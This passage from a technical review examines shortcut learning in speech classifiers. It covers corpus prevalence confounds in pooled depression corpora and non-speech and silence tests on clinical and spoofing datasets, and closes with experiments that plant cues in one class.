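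Linear classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data in clusters of unequal size. Ill speakers with the hum would form a large cluster, and ill speakers without it a small one. The networks learned the features of large clusters faster and still gave them more weight at the end of training, provided the recordings within a cluster varied. This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' result, because they counted only reliance on the shortcut beyond the optimum, while Lim and colleagues showed that the optimum itself favours the shortcut.

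### Corpus-only AUC

Prevalence turns the identity of a corpus into a cue. If a classifier recognises that recording x comes from corpus k, where a share p_k of speakers is positive, the best prediction is

log-odds(y = 1) = ln(p_k / (1 − p_k)) + ln(P(x | y = 1, k) / P(x | y = 0, k))

The first term is the same for everyone in a corpus, and if prevalence is equal across corpora, it is the same for every corpus. The second term depends on how the person sounds compared with others in the same corpus.

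Polak and colleagues measure how much the first term can achieve alone. They imagine a predictor that knows only each speaker's corpus and gives everyone in corpus k the score p_k. The AUC compares every positive speaker with every negative one, and counts a win as 1 and a tie as ½. Let P_k and N_k be the numbers of positive and negative speakers in corpus k, and P and N the totals. A positive speaker from corpus j wins against a negative speaker from corpus k if p_j > p_k, and ties if the prevalences are equal. Hence

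AUC_corpus = [Σ P_j N_k over pairs with p_j > p_k + ½ Σ P_j N_k over pairs with p_j = p_k] / (P N)

The ties include all comparisons within a corpus.

Suppose two corpora have 100 speakers each, with 50 positive speakers in the first and 10 in the second. Pairing each of the 60 positive speakers with each of the 140 negative speakers gives 8,400 pairs. A predictor that uses no audio and simply gives everyone in the first corpus a higher score ranks the positive speaker higher in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs and lower in 10 × 50 = 500. The other 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 pairs are ties, which count as half. The predictor's AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.738 on the combined corpora, but 0.5 within either one.

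Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting this figure from a model's AUC and crediting the rest to speech. Suppose the tremor cue is right 75% of the time in both corpora. Its AUC alone is 0.75, and an optimal combination of tremor and corpus gives 0.839. Subtracting 0.738 would credit speech with only 0.101, although speech alone is 0.25 above chance. Both cues rank some of the same positive-negative pairs correctly, so their contributions to the AUC aren't additive.

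The combination also gives the same 25% probability of being ill to someone with the tremor in the 10% corpus and someone without it in the 50% corpus. That probability is correct for these corpora, but a clinic can't use it to find out what a voice reveals about illness.

### Pneumonia and PTSD

The same problem appeared earlier in radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, in which 34.2% and 1.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within the first system and 0.733 within the second. Much of its pooled score therefore came from ranking the first system's patients above the second's.

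The team then varied the prevalence deliberately. Each of five training cohorts had 10,000 patients from each system and an overall prevalence of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the systems. With 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images pooled from the same systems and 0.732 at a third one. With 9.9% at the first and 0.1% at the second, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 at the third system. The third system had only 39 cases, so its figures are uncertain, but the rise on the pooled images is large. Because the team held the number of patients and the overall prevalence constant, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals at their natural prevalence.

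In one collection of PTSD videos, the source almost determines the label. Rizwan, Khan and Kamran (2026), in *Is It PTSD or the Production?*, traced its 634 public videos to 13 sources. Eleven sources contain only one label, and the other two each contain one PTSD video and otherwise only controls. By the formula above, the source alone would give an AUC above 0.99. Most PTSD videos are veterans' testimonials and news clips, while most controls are celebrity interviews.

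Rizwan and colleagues' voice model reached an AUC of 0.992 when they split the data by person. It reached 0.716 on 134 videos for which file properties such as resolution and bitrate no longer predicted the label. Those videos also came from sources absent from training, so the drop isn't due to file properties alone. A simpler classifier using only the interviewee's speech still reached 0.886 on these videos. But a classifier using only the interviewee's transcript reached 0.923, so the voice classifier may have drawn on what people talked about.

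### The audit of five depression corpora

Polak and colleagues' audit concerns less extreme data of a kind that researchers often pool. The corpora differ in size, language and prevalence:

| Corpus | Language and task | Speakers | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Androids-Read | Italian, reading a passage | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| DAIC-WOZ | English, interview | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Mandarin, answering prompts | 162 | 30 (19%) |
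| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin, interview | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin, reading and introduction | 88 | 10 (11%) |

The corpus-only AUC of 0.697 for these 590 speakers depends heavily on Androids-Read, because more than half of the comparisons that the corpus-only predictor gets right involve a depressed speaker from that corpus.

The team converted all audio to 16 kHz, normalised the level and computed one vector per speaker with eGeMAPS and with each of five pretrained encoders. They then trained a logistic regression on each of the six representations to predict the corpus. All six classifiers identified it almost without error, and accuracy was still 99.5% to 100% without EATD, the largest corpus.

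They evaluated depression detection in two ways. In pooled cross-validation, they divided all speakers into five parts and tested on each part in turn, so every corpus could contribute to both training and test. In the other, they trained on four corpora and tested on the fifth. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over 30 random divisions.

| Representation | Held-out corpus | Pooled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
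| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |

Of the six classifiers, only XLS-R beat the corpus-only predictor on the pooled data, and none did better than guessing on a held-out corpus. Their AUCs are all slightly below 0.5, but this is weak evidence that they learned to rank depressed speakers below the others, since all six were tested on the same speakers and two corpora have very few depressed ones. In MPDD-Young, for instance, the AUC from guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

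The gap doesn't measure the base-rate shortcut, because the two protocols differ in other ways. A held-out corpus usually also brings a new task, often a new language and sometimes a new definition of depression. The protocols also weight the training data differently. The pooled protocol gives depressed and non-depressed speakers equal total weight across all corpora, which leaves the differences between corpora in place. The held-out protocol gives the classes equal weight within each corpus, which removes the link between corpus and label from training. Polak and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap as the corpus's share of the pooled AUC, and rely on two further experiments.

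### Shuffling labels within each corpus

The first experiment shuffled the depression labels among the speakers within each corpus. Androids-Read still has 58 speakers labelled depressed, but they are now chosen at random. A classifier can no longer learn from these labels how depressed speakers differ from others in the same corpus, but it can still learn that Italian recordings are more often labelled depressed.

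They repeated this 200 times and measured the gap that remained between the protocols, averaged over four pretrained encoders. For the three Mandarin corpora, the corpus-only AUC was 0.567 and the gap was 0.003. Adding DAIC-WOZ raised them to 0.621 and 0.023, and adding Androids-Read raised them to 0.697 and 0.060. So the classifiers do pick up base rates, and more so where the base rates differ more. But each step also added a language, and we can't tell from three overlapping sets of corpora which change widened the gap.

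*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to phone sensor data recorded while people with and without Parkinson's disease walked. The healthy participants were usually younger. The classifiers' AUCs were above 0.81, and still about 0.7 after the team shuffled the diagnoses within groups of the same sex and age range. When the team first matched patients and controls for age and sex, the AUC after shuffling fell to 0.5, as it should if the classifier can't use age or sex.

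A year later the group found that the test can exaggerate. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that for a feature X, a label Y and a confounder A, shuffling within the levels of A leaves an average covariance between feature and label of

Cov(X, A) · Cov(Y, A) / Var(A)

Cov(X, A) can include an effect of the disease. If depression flattens the voice, a corpus in which half the speakers are depressed will sound flatter on average than one in which a tenth are. A classifier trained on shuffled labels can then still gain from flat voices, and the test will count this gain as an effect of the corpus. The estimate is right only if the disease has no effect on the feature, so the 0.060 for the five depression corpora may overstate how much recording conditions and other corpus differences contribute.

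### Equal prevalence

In the second experiment, Polak and colleagues removed speakers until every corpus had a prevalence of 19%, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. As a control, they removed about as many speakers but kept each corpus's original prevalence. They also tried reweighting the training data instead of removing speakers. The table gives the gap between the two protocols.

| Condition | Speakers | Corpus-only AUC | Gap, eGeMAPS | Gap, WavLM-Base |
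|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 590 | 0.697 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| Fewer speakers, same prevalences | 455 | 0.697 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
| Equal prevalences | 454 | 0.501 | −0.032 | 0.023 |
| Reweighting | 590 | 0.697 | 0.052 | 0.194 |
| Reweighting, equal weight per corpus | 590 | 0.697 | 0.058 | 0.193 |

Equalising the prevalences reduced the gap for WavLM-Base from 0.206 to 0.023, while removing speakers without changing the prevalences had almost no effect. This is the audit's best evidence that base rates drive the gap, but the intervals are wide. For WavLM-Base, the interval for the remaining gap is −0.067 to 0.115, and the upper end is more than half the original gap. For eGeMAPS, the interval is −0.106 to 0.042. These figures come from a separate analysis, in which the eGeMAPS gap on all data is 0.113 instead of the 0.154 in the main results.

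Equalising the base rates reduced the WavLM-Base gap by 0.183, but shuffling the labels left an average gap of only 0.060. This is puzzling, because if base rates alone produced most of the gap, they should produce a larger one with shuffled labels too. Shuffled labels may be hard to learn from, because a classifier with hundreds of inputs partly fits the random labels and learns the corpus cue less well.

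Equalising could also lower the pooled AUC by removing cases that are easier to detect. To bring the depression rate in Androids-Read down to 19%, it keeps only about 13 of the 58 depressed speakers alongside the 54 non-depressed ones. The equalised data has about 86 depressed speakers, and the control about 116. If depression is easier to detect in Androids-Read than elsewhere, losing most of its cases would lower the pooled AUC even without a shortcut. The audit doesn't report the pooled classifiers' AUC within each corpus, which would help to settle this because differences in base rate between corpora can't raise it.

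### Why reweighting failed for WavLM-Base

Polak and colleagues don't recommend discarding training data in practice, and reweighting keeps every speaker. For a target prevalence p*, each depressed speaker in corpus k gets the weight p*/p_k and each non-depressed speaker gets (1 − p*)/(1 − p_k), where p_k is the prevalence of depression in that corpus. With a target of 19%, a depressed speaker in Androids-Read gets a weight of 0.37 and a non-depressed one 1.68, so the corpus acts in training as if its prevalence were 19%. The test data keeps its original prevalences, so a classifier still benefits if it continues to score Italian recordings higher. Reweighting roughly halved the gap for eGeMAPS but reduced it only from 0.206 to 0.194 for WavLM-Base.

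The number of features may explain the difference. WavLM-Base gives 768 features per speaker, and about 472 speakers are available for training in each round. With more features than speakers, a linear classifier can usually separate the two classes perfectly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) explains that in this case, logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies. Changing their weights doesn't move it as long as the weights stay positive, but removing examples can. With the 88 eGeMAPS features, perfect separation is much less likely, so the classifier has to trade some errors against others, and the weights affect where the boundary lies.

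*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows this contrast in a mathematical model. Reweighted logistic regression does not rely on the shortcut when it has only two features, but with a very large number of additional noise features it can be wrong on more than two thirds of the cases in its worst group. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that the effect of weights on neural networks also fades as training continues.

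Polak and colleagues did use regularisation, which can restore some of the effect of the weights, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Compressing the WavLM-Base embeddings to 88 numbers and reweighting again could test it. The result might still not apply to systems that retrain the encoder, because the audit used only frozen encoders, and retraining can strengthen or weaken the traces of the corpus in the embedding.

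## Can the label be predicted from the parts without speech?

Labels can't be counted per room or microphone if nobody documented which ones were used. But speech recordings contain pauses, and usually a moment before the first word and after the last, when the microphone picks up little except background noise. If a classifier can predict the diagnosis from these parts alone, it is probably using something other than speech.

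### How the test works

The test starts with a voice activity detector, a program that estimates how likely each short stretch of audio is to contain speech. The researcher discards the speech it finds, trains a classifier to predict the label from the rest, and compares the classifier's score on held-out speakers with chance. In April 2026, Gauder and colleagues released a public toolkit that does this for any labelled speech dataset. Under its criterion, a dataset is suspect if the classifier beats chance.

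*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the method. The detector scored windows of 0.1 seconds, and the team counted those below 0.5 as non-speech. They then computed features for each non-speech region separately. The output of wav2vec 2.0 at any instant depends on the surrounding audio, so if it had processed the whole file, its output for a pause could have contained information about the words on either side. A small neural network scored the features in five-second chunks, and the average over chunks was the recording's score. The team repeated eight-fold cross-validation with 50 random divisions.

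The repetitions show how much the AUC depends on the division, but not how much it would change with other speakers. For P patients and N controls, the AUC from guessing has a standard deviation of roughly

√((P + N + 1) / (12 P N))

For ADReSSo, a challenge dataset of 81 patients and 77 controls drawn from the Pitt corpus, the AUC from guessing has a standard deviation of 0.05. The non-speech classifiers reached a mean AUC of 0.66. For a Chilean dataset of 21 patients and 18 controls, the standard deviation is 0.09, and the classifiers reached 0.75. Guessing would rarely score this high, but each figure is the highest of several combinations of features and preprocessing, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

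In the Chilean data, the files' sampling rates suggest a cause. The files of 16 patients and 2 controls were recorded at 11,025 Hz, while those of 11 controls and no patients were at 44,100 Hz. Sampling rate alone would give an AUC of 0.90, calculated in the same way as the corpus-only AUC. The team had converted every file to 11,025 Hz before the test, but the original rate probably corresponds to a particular device, and the device's noise remains after conversion.

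The cause is less clear for ADReSSo. Sixteen controls and no patients have MP3 files with a constant bitrate, and the team found that the noise between 14 and 16 kHz reliably indicates the bitrate mode. But the classifiers received audio sampled at 16 kHz, which contains nothing above 8 kHz, so they could use this cue only if the noise also differs at lower frequencies. Even a classifier that recognised all 16 files and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of only 0.60, so bitrate can't be the whole explanation.

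### Alzheimer's and dysarthria corpora

The original Pitt recordings gave a much stronger result. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease through Speech*, cut out the silences using timestamps from manual transcripts, joined each participant's silences into one file and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds. They kept one recording per participant, so nobody was in both the training and test sets. They did the same with recordings of Mandarin speakers and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had removed noise from Pitt recordings and evened out their volume. The table gives the accuracy, with the percentage of participants in the larger group as a baseline.

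| Recordings | Larger group | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | about 63% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, denoised and normalised by Liu and colleagues | about 63% | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 50% | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 51% | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 59% | 81.0% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, silence gave better results than the participants' own speech, which gave 90.3%. After denoising, silence did no better than always answering "Alzheimer's". Denoising barely changed the result for full Mandarin recordings (from 81.0% to 80.7%), so it probably doesn't remove much information about the disease. Most of the 15 points lost on full Pitt recordings therefore probably came from noise. The ADReSSo result is still about three standard deviations above its baseline, which is consistent with the AUC of 0.66.

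Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, with the participant's diagnosis as the label. It was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. The interviewers don't have the disease, though they may speak differently to someone who does. Liu and colleagues don't state whether the interviewers' recordings came from sessions used in training. If they did, the classifier could have recognised individual sessions.

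In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) compared seven dysarthria classifiers on speech and on non-speech. They left out one speaker at a time, trained on the others and labelled the left-out speaker by majority vote over that person's recordings. On UA-Speech, all seven did better on non-speech, and one that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients scored 100%, up from 81% on speech. On TORGO, six of the seven did better on non-speech, and the best classified every speaker correctly, compared with 71% from speech.

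Only classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0 scored low on non-speech. With an unmodified encoder, accuracy was 58% on both corpora, which Schu and colleagues attribute to the encoder's robustness to noise. But on UA-Speech the same classifier got only 55% from speech, and always answering "dysarthric" would give 54%. Because it learned almost nothing from speech, its low score on non-speech there isn't evidence that the encoder filters out the room. When the team retrained the encoder as well, accuracy on non-speech was 98% on UA-Speech but still 58% on TORGO, which they suspect has too little material for retraining.

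The team also estimated that the signal-to-noise ratio was 11 dB lower for dysarthric speakers than for controls in UA-Speech, and 6 dB lower in TORGO. Quiet speech also lowers this ratio, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the rooms or equipment differed. The non-speech results are better evidence because they don't depend directly on how loudly someone speaks.

### Silence in spoofing and deepfake data

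In the medical studies, researchers mostly tested what the silence sounds like, while *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) tested how long it lasts. In ASVspoof 2019, genuine recordings usually have longer silences at the start and end than fakes do. Developers of text-to-speech systems typically trim the silence from their training data, so the systems learn to produce speech without it.

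A small network that received only the duration of each file's opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1% on the evaluation data, with an accuracy of up to 85%. On the development data the error rate was 31.1%, because fewer of the synthesis methods there had clearly shorter silences. Duration alone came surprisingly close to the performance of three larger networks that received the whole recording, which had error rates of 5.9% to 8.3%.

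The cue also worked on the 2021 edition, with error rates of 19.9% and 17.4% on two of its tasks. The organisers kept the non-speech segments in the main evaluation data but removed them from a hidden subset. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that detectors did notably worse on the hidden subset, especially against text-to-speech. Voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording, reproduces the silences of the original.

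A positive non-speech test means something different for spoofing data than for medical data. The hum of a clinic's ventilation does not come from the patient, but a synthesis system has to produce everything in the file, including the silence. Faint noise that the system imitates badly can therefore be legitimate evidence of a fake. Müller and colleagues and the ASVspoof organisers both say that duration should not be a cue, while the content of the silence may be one. It makes sense to test duration alone and, separately, excerpts of equal length. Only a positive result on the duration test clearly points to a fault in the dataset.

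Audio-video deepfake datasets can have the opposite bias to ASVspoof, where a longer silence indicates a genuine recording. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that fakes in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of near silence, whereas genuine videos begin with noise. They ranked the files by how long the amplitude took to pass a very low threshold, which gave an AUC of 0.984 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.982 on AV-Deepfake1M. Applying the ASVspoof rule to these datasets would reverse the ranking and give an AUC of about 0.02.

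Smeu and colleagues suspect that the generated audio was slightly shorter than the video, and that padding filled the gap. Their comparison of different kinds of fakes in FakeAVCeleb fits this. The opening silence perfectly separated genuine videos from those where only the audio was fake, but the AUC was 0.624 when only the video was fake. They found no such cue in AVLips and DFDC, two other datasets whose fakes keep the real audio. In FakeAVCeleb, the silence at the end also predicted the label, with an AUC above 0.99, as did the maximum volume, with an AUC of 0.676.

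### Five clinical corpora

Jouaiti and Ma applied the test to five clinical corpora in September 2026. They trained the same type of classifier on the first second of each recording, on the full recording and on the joined non-speech segments, before and after denoising. About 80% of speakers were in the training set and 20% in the test set. Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL contain people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls. For UCLASS, where everyone stutters, the label is the recording site. The table gives weighted F1.

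| Corpus | Features | First second | Full | Non-speech | First second, denoised | Full, denoised | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | ComParE | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | eGeMAPS | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Extended DAIC | ComParE | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
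| Extended DAIC | eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Extended DAIC | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS (site) | ComParE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| UCLASS (site) | eGeMAPS | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| UCLASS (site) | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | ComParE | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
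| MDVR-KCL | eGeMAPS | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MDVR-KCL | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | ComParE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | eGeMAPS | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Neurovoz | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that, across all datasets, classifiers given only the non-speech parts frequently did as well as or better than those given full recordings. But on the raw audio, non-speech did better in every comparison only in TORGO and UCLASS. In DAIC it did better in one of three comparisons and tied in another, and in the two Parkinson's corpora it did better in none.

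The DAIC scores are hard to distinguish from those of a classifier that has learned nothing. ComParE scored 0.67 on non-speech, while always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With wav2vec 2.0, all three raw conditions scored 0.74. The test set has about 55 speakers, and if 45 of them were not depressed, always answering "not depressed" would also score 0.74. Equal scores for speech and non-speech suggest a shortcut only if both are clearly higher than this baseline.

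TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set has about three. A classifier that assigns each speaker to a class at random would get all three right one time in eight, however many recordings each made. The difference between 0.82 and 0.90 could come from a single speaker. TORGO is still suspect, mainly because Schu and colleagues tested every speaker in turn and found the same thing.

MDVR-KCL is nearly as small, with 37 speakers, about seven of them in the test set. Denoising raised the ComParE score on non-speech from 0.52 to 0.87, but the wav2vec 2.0 score only from 0.46 to 0.54. One or two speakers could account for most of the ComParE increase.

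Neurovoz is more puzzling. According to its protocol, everyone was recorded in the same environment with the same equipment, yet classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on the non-speech segments. Random guessing would score about 0.5, since patients and controls are nearly equal in number. With about 22 test speakers, the result could be luck. Staff may also have recorded the two groups differently without documenting it, or the non-speech segments may contain traces of the disease.

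The results are most coherent for UCLASS, where denoising lowered the non-speech score with all three feature sets, as expected if background noise reveals the site. The paper doesn't report how many recordings came from each site, so the baseline score from always naming the larger site is unknown. But the scores of 0.60 and 0.61 in other conditions make it less likely that this baseline is as high as the 0.89 that wav2vec 2.0 reached on non-speech.

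Jouaiti and Ma tried predicting the label from the first second of each recording because it often contains no speech. The first second was speech-free in 85% of TORGO recordings and 84% of DAIC recordings, but in only 10% of Neurovoz recordings, so a good score on Neurovoz may come from speech. They also equalised the level of the TORGO recordings because loudness had contributed most to the predictions. The eGeMAPS classifier still scored 0.92 on non-speech, so level was not the only cue.

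### Symptoms, missed speech and denoising

A classifier can beat chance on non-speech segments without using the room or the microphone, for example by detecting a symptom. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among the candidate markers of the disease, and a neurological condition can also affect breathing. Liu and colleagues cut every file to the same length, which removes the total amount of silence as a cue but not necessarily the number of pauses. Joining many short pauses creates more abrupt transitions than joining a few long ones, and a classifier could detect these transitions. Kopar and colleagues processed each region separately to avoid them.

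A better control is to take one uninterrupted stretch of the same length from each recording, preferably from before the participant starts to speak. This stretch contains no joins and no pauses between phrases. If the classifier does as well on it, frequent pauses aren't the explanation. Audible breathing might remain, so ideally each session would also include a few seconds recorded in the empty room.

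Severity can also help distinguish a symptom from a recording cue. A symptom should usually be stronger in people who are more ill, while a ventilation fan should sound the same for mild and severe cases recorded in the same room. Kopar and colleagues could predict the diagnosis in ADReSSo from non-speech better than chance, but not participants' scores on a standard cognitive test. This is consistent with a recording cue, but the evidence is weak because a signal that barely separates the groups would predict the scores poorly whatever its source. Testing whether non-speech predicts severity among patients alone would be more informative, provided the clinic didn't change rooms or equipment as it recruited more severe cases.

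Speech can also remain in the supposedly silent parts. Detectors tend to miss quiet or unusual speech, which may be more common in patients than in controls. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) ran voice activity detectors on recordings of disordered speech. The detectors marked about 8,000 utterances as containing no speech, and the paper treats such errors as affecting some conditions more than others. If a detector misses dysarthric speech more often, the "non-speech" of dysarthric speakers will contain more speech, which a classifier can use to predict the label.

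How much speech remains in the non-speech segments depends on the detector's threshold. Gauder's group counted a window as non-speech if its score was below 0.5, while Jouaiti and Ma set the threshold at 0.8, so they also kept stretches that the detector scored as more likely than not to be speech. Repeating their test with a lower threshold and cutting a margin around each detected word would show whether this affected their scores. Manual annotation is less likely to miss speech. For the Chilean dataset, annotators had marked all speech by hand, including coughs, laughs and filled pauses such as "um". The non-speech results were similar to those with the automatic detector, so missed speech can't explain the result for that dataset.

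Denoising can test whether background noise is the cue, and it gave a clear result on the Pitt corpus, but it can also fail to remove a cue or add one. Amiri and colleagues used a speech enhancement model to clean their emotional speech, which had a different background noise for each emotion, and trained a classifier on the result. With the noise originally 10 dB below the speech, the classifier was right 85.4% of the time on new recordings cleaned by the same model, compared with 59.3% for clean speech, so the cleaned recordings still contained information about the noise.

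This could be leftover noise or artefacts of denoising. A classifier trained on the output of a second enhancement model still scored 74.6% on the output of the first, so at least part of the cue isn't specific to one model. In ADReSSo, noise reduction even raised the AUC of wav2vec 2.0 on non-speech. If the score falls after denoising, noise was probably part of the cue, but noise may still be the cue if the score doesn't fall.

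UCLASS suggests a more direct control for datasets with documented recording sites, which is to test whether a classifier can tell the sites apart using only people with the same diagnosis. If it can, the recordings differ by site regardless of how the disease affects speech or breathing. Counting the diagnoses at each site then shows whether a classifier could use that difference to predict the diagnosis.

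### When a chance result clears a dataset

A score at chance is much weaker evidence than a score well above chance. Ferrer and colleagues write that the non-speech test can only sometimes diagnose a problem with recording conditions.

The outcome depends heavily on the classifier. In *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets*, the non-speech classifiers were close to chance on the original, undenoised ADReSSo recordings. Liu and colleagues reached 98.9% on silence from the original Pitt corpus, the source of the ADReSSo recordings. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the gap, because they still reached 87.6% with ready-made ComParE features and a standard classifier. The challenge organisers may have chosen less biased recordings by chance. Preprocessing may also have contributed, because the ADReSSo study subtracted the mean of each feature before classification.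 If the study did this separately for each recording, as its description suggests, it removed much of what a steady background noise contributes.

The test also covers only part of the channel. In the formula y = h * x + n, the speech x is zero during a pause, so only the noise n and the last echoes remain. The filter h, which describes the room and the microphone, affects the speech itself. If all phones in a study set the signal to zero when nobody spoke, the non-speech segments would be identical for patients and controls. A classifier would then score at chance on them, even if all patients had been recorded in a tiled room and all controls in a carpeted one. The ADReSSo team warns that differences in recording conditions may be more noticeable in speech than in non-speech.

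Small samples are another reason. With 21 patients and 18 controls, an AUC has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the test would usually miss a cue with a true AUC of 0.6. Comparing a few measured properties of the recordings doesn't solve this, because two groups can have the same average noise level and still have different kinds of noise. In the ADReSSo training data, Kopar and colleagues found no significant difference in noise level between patients and controls. A measure of reverberation did differ there, but not in the test data.

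A researcher can measure how sensitive the test is by adding a faint hum to the patients' recordings and making it gradually louder until the classifier beats chance. If the classifier can detect a hum well below the existing background noise but does no better than chance on the original recordings, those recordings are unlikely to contain a strong cue of that kind. The room and microphone response need a separate check, such as playing the same test sound through a loudspeaker in each room and recording it with the study's equipment.

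## How can one show that a trained model uses the shortcut?

The non-speech test trains a new classifier on a dataset's silences, so it shows whether they predict the label but not whether an existing detector, trained on whole recordings, relies on them. Even if a model's embeddings contain a predictive cue, the model may make little use of it.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured both how well each of the 12 layers of the WavLM Base encoder encodes silence and how much a detector trained on that layer relies on it. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small spoofing detector on each layer's output, using ASVspoof 2019, where genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fakes. A linear probe predicted the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, explaining roughly 74% of its variance. But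 when they trimmed the silence from the test recordings only, the increase in equal error rate ranged from 6.3 percentage points on layer 4 to 19.9 on layer 1, a threefold difference that the probe results did not predict.

A correlation between a model's scores and a property of the recordings doesn't show that the model uses that property either. If a Parkinson's detector gives higher scores to noisier recordings, it may be using the noise. But the hospital may also have recorded its sickest patients at the bedside, near noisy equipment, and the detector may be responding to their voices. Adding noise to a random half of the recordings separates the two explanations, because severity can't influence which recordings get the noise. If the scores rise in that half, the added noise caused the rise. The researcher still has to check that the detector responded to the noise itself and not to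 the way it distorted or covered the speech.

### Planting a cue in one class

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, introduced a test in which the researchers create the shortcut themselves. They modified one class of ASVspoof 2019, for example by adding white noise to all the genuine training recordings, so that a detector could learn that noise means genuine. They then tested the detector once with noise in the genuine recordings, as in training, and once with noise only in the fakes, so that the cue pointed to the wrong class. They also ran the experiment with the noise in the fake training recordings.

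In an extended study, Sahidullah and the same three colleagues added controls in which both classes get the modification. They compared a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical method, with AASIST, a neural network that takes the raw waveform. They trained AASIST with RawBoost, which randomly distorts the training recordings to make the detector more robust. The table gives the equal error rates in percent. In the last two columns, the first figure is for a cue planted in the genuine training recordings and the second is for one planted in the fakes.

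| Modification | Detector | Both classes, training and test | Both classes, test only | Cue kept | Cue swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | GMM | 23.59 | 52.55 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 |
| White noise | AASIST | 4.05 | 14.71 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 99.82 / 99.95 |
| MP3 compression | GMM | 12.23 | 44.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 |
| MP3 compression | AASIST | 3.12 | 3.71 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 35.96 / 36.03 |
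| Zeros in place of non-speech | GMM | 31.79 | 65.10 | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 |
| Zeros in place of non-speech | AASIST | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.33 / 0.56 | 1.90 / 27.06 |
| µ-law quantisation | GMM | 8.69 | 8.30 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 |
| µ-law quantisation | AASIST | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.98 / 1.62 | 2.26 / 1.64 |
| Loudness change | GMM | 8.22 | 8.70 | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 |
| Loudness change | AASIST | 2.98 | 2.31 | 2.20 / 1.32 | 7.79 / 9.88 |

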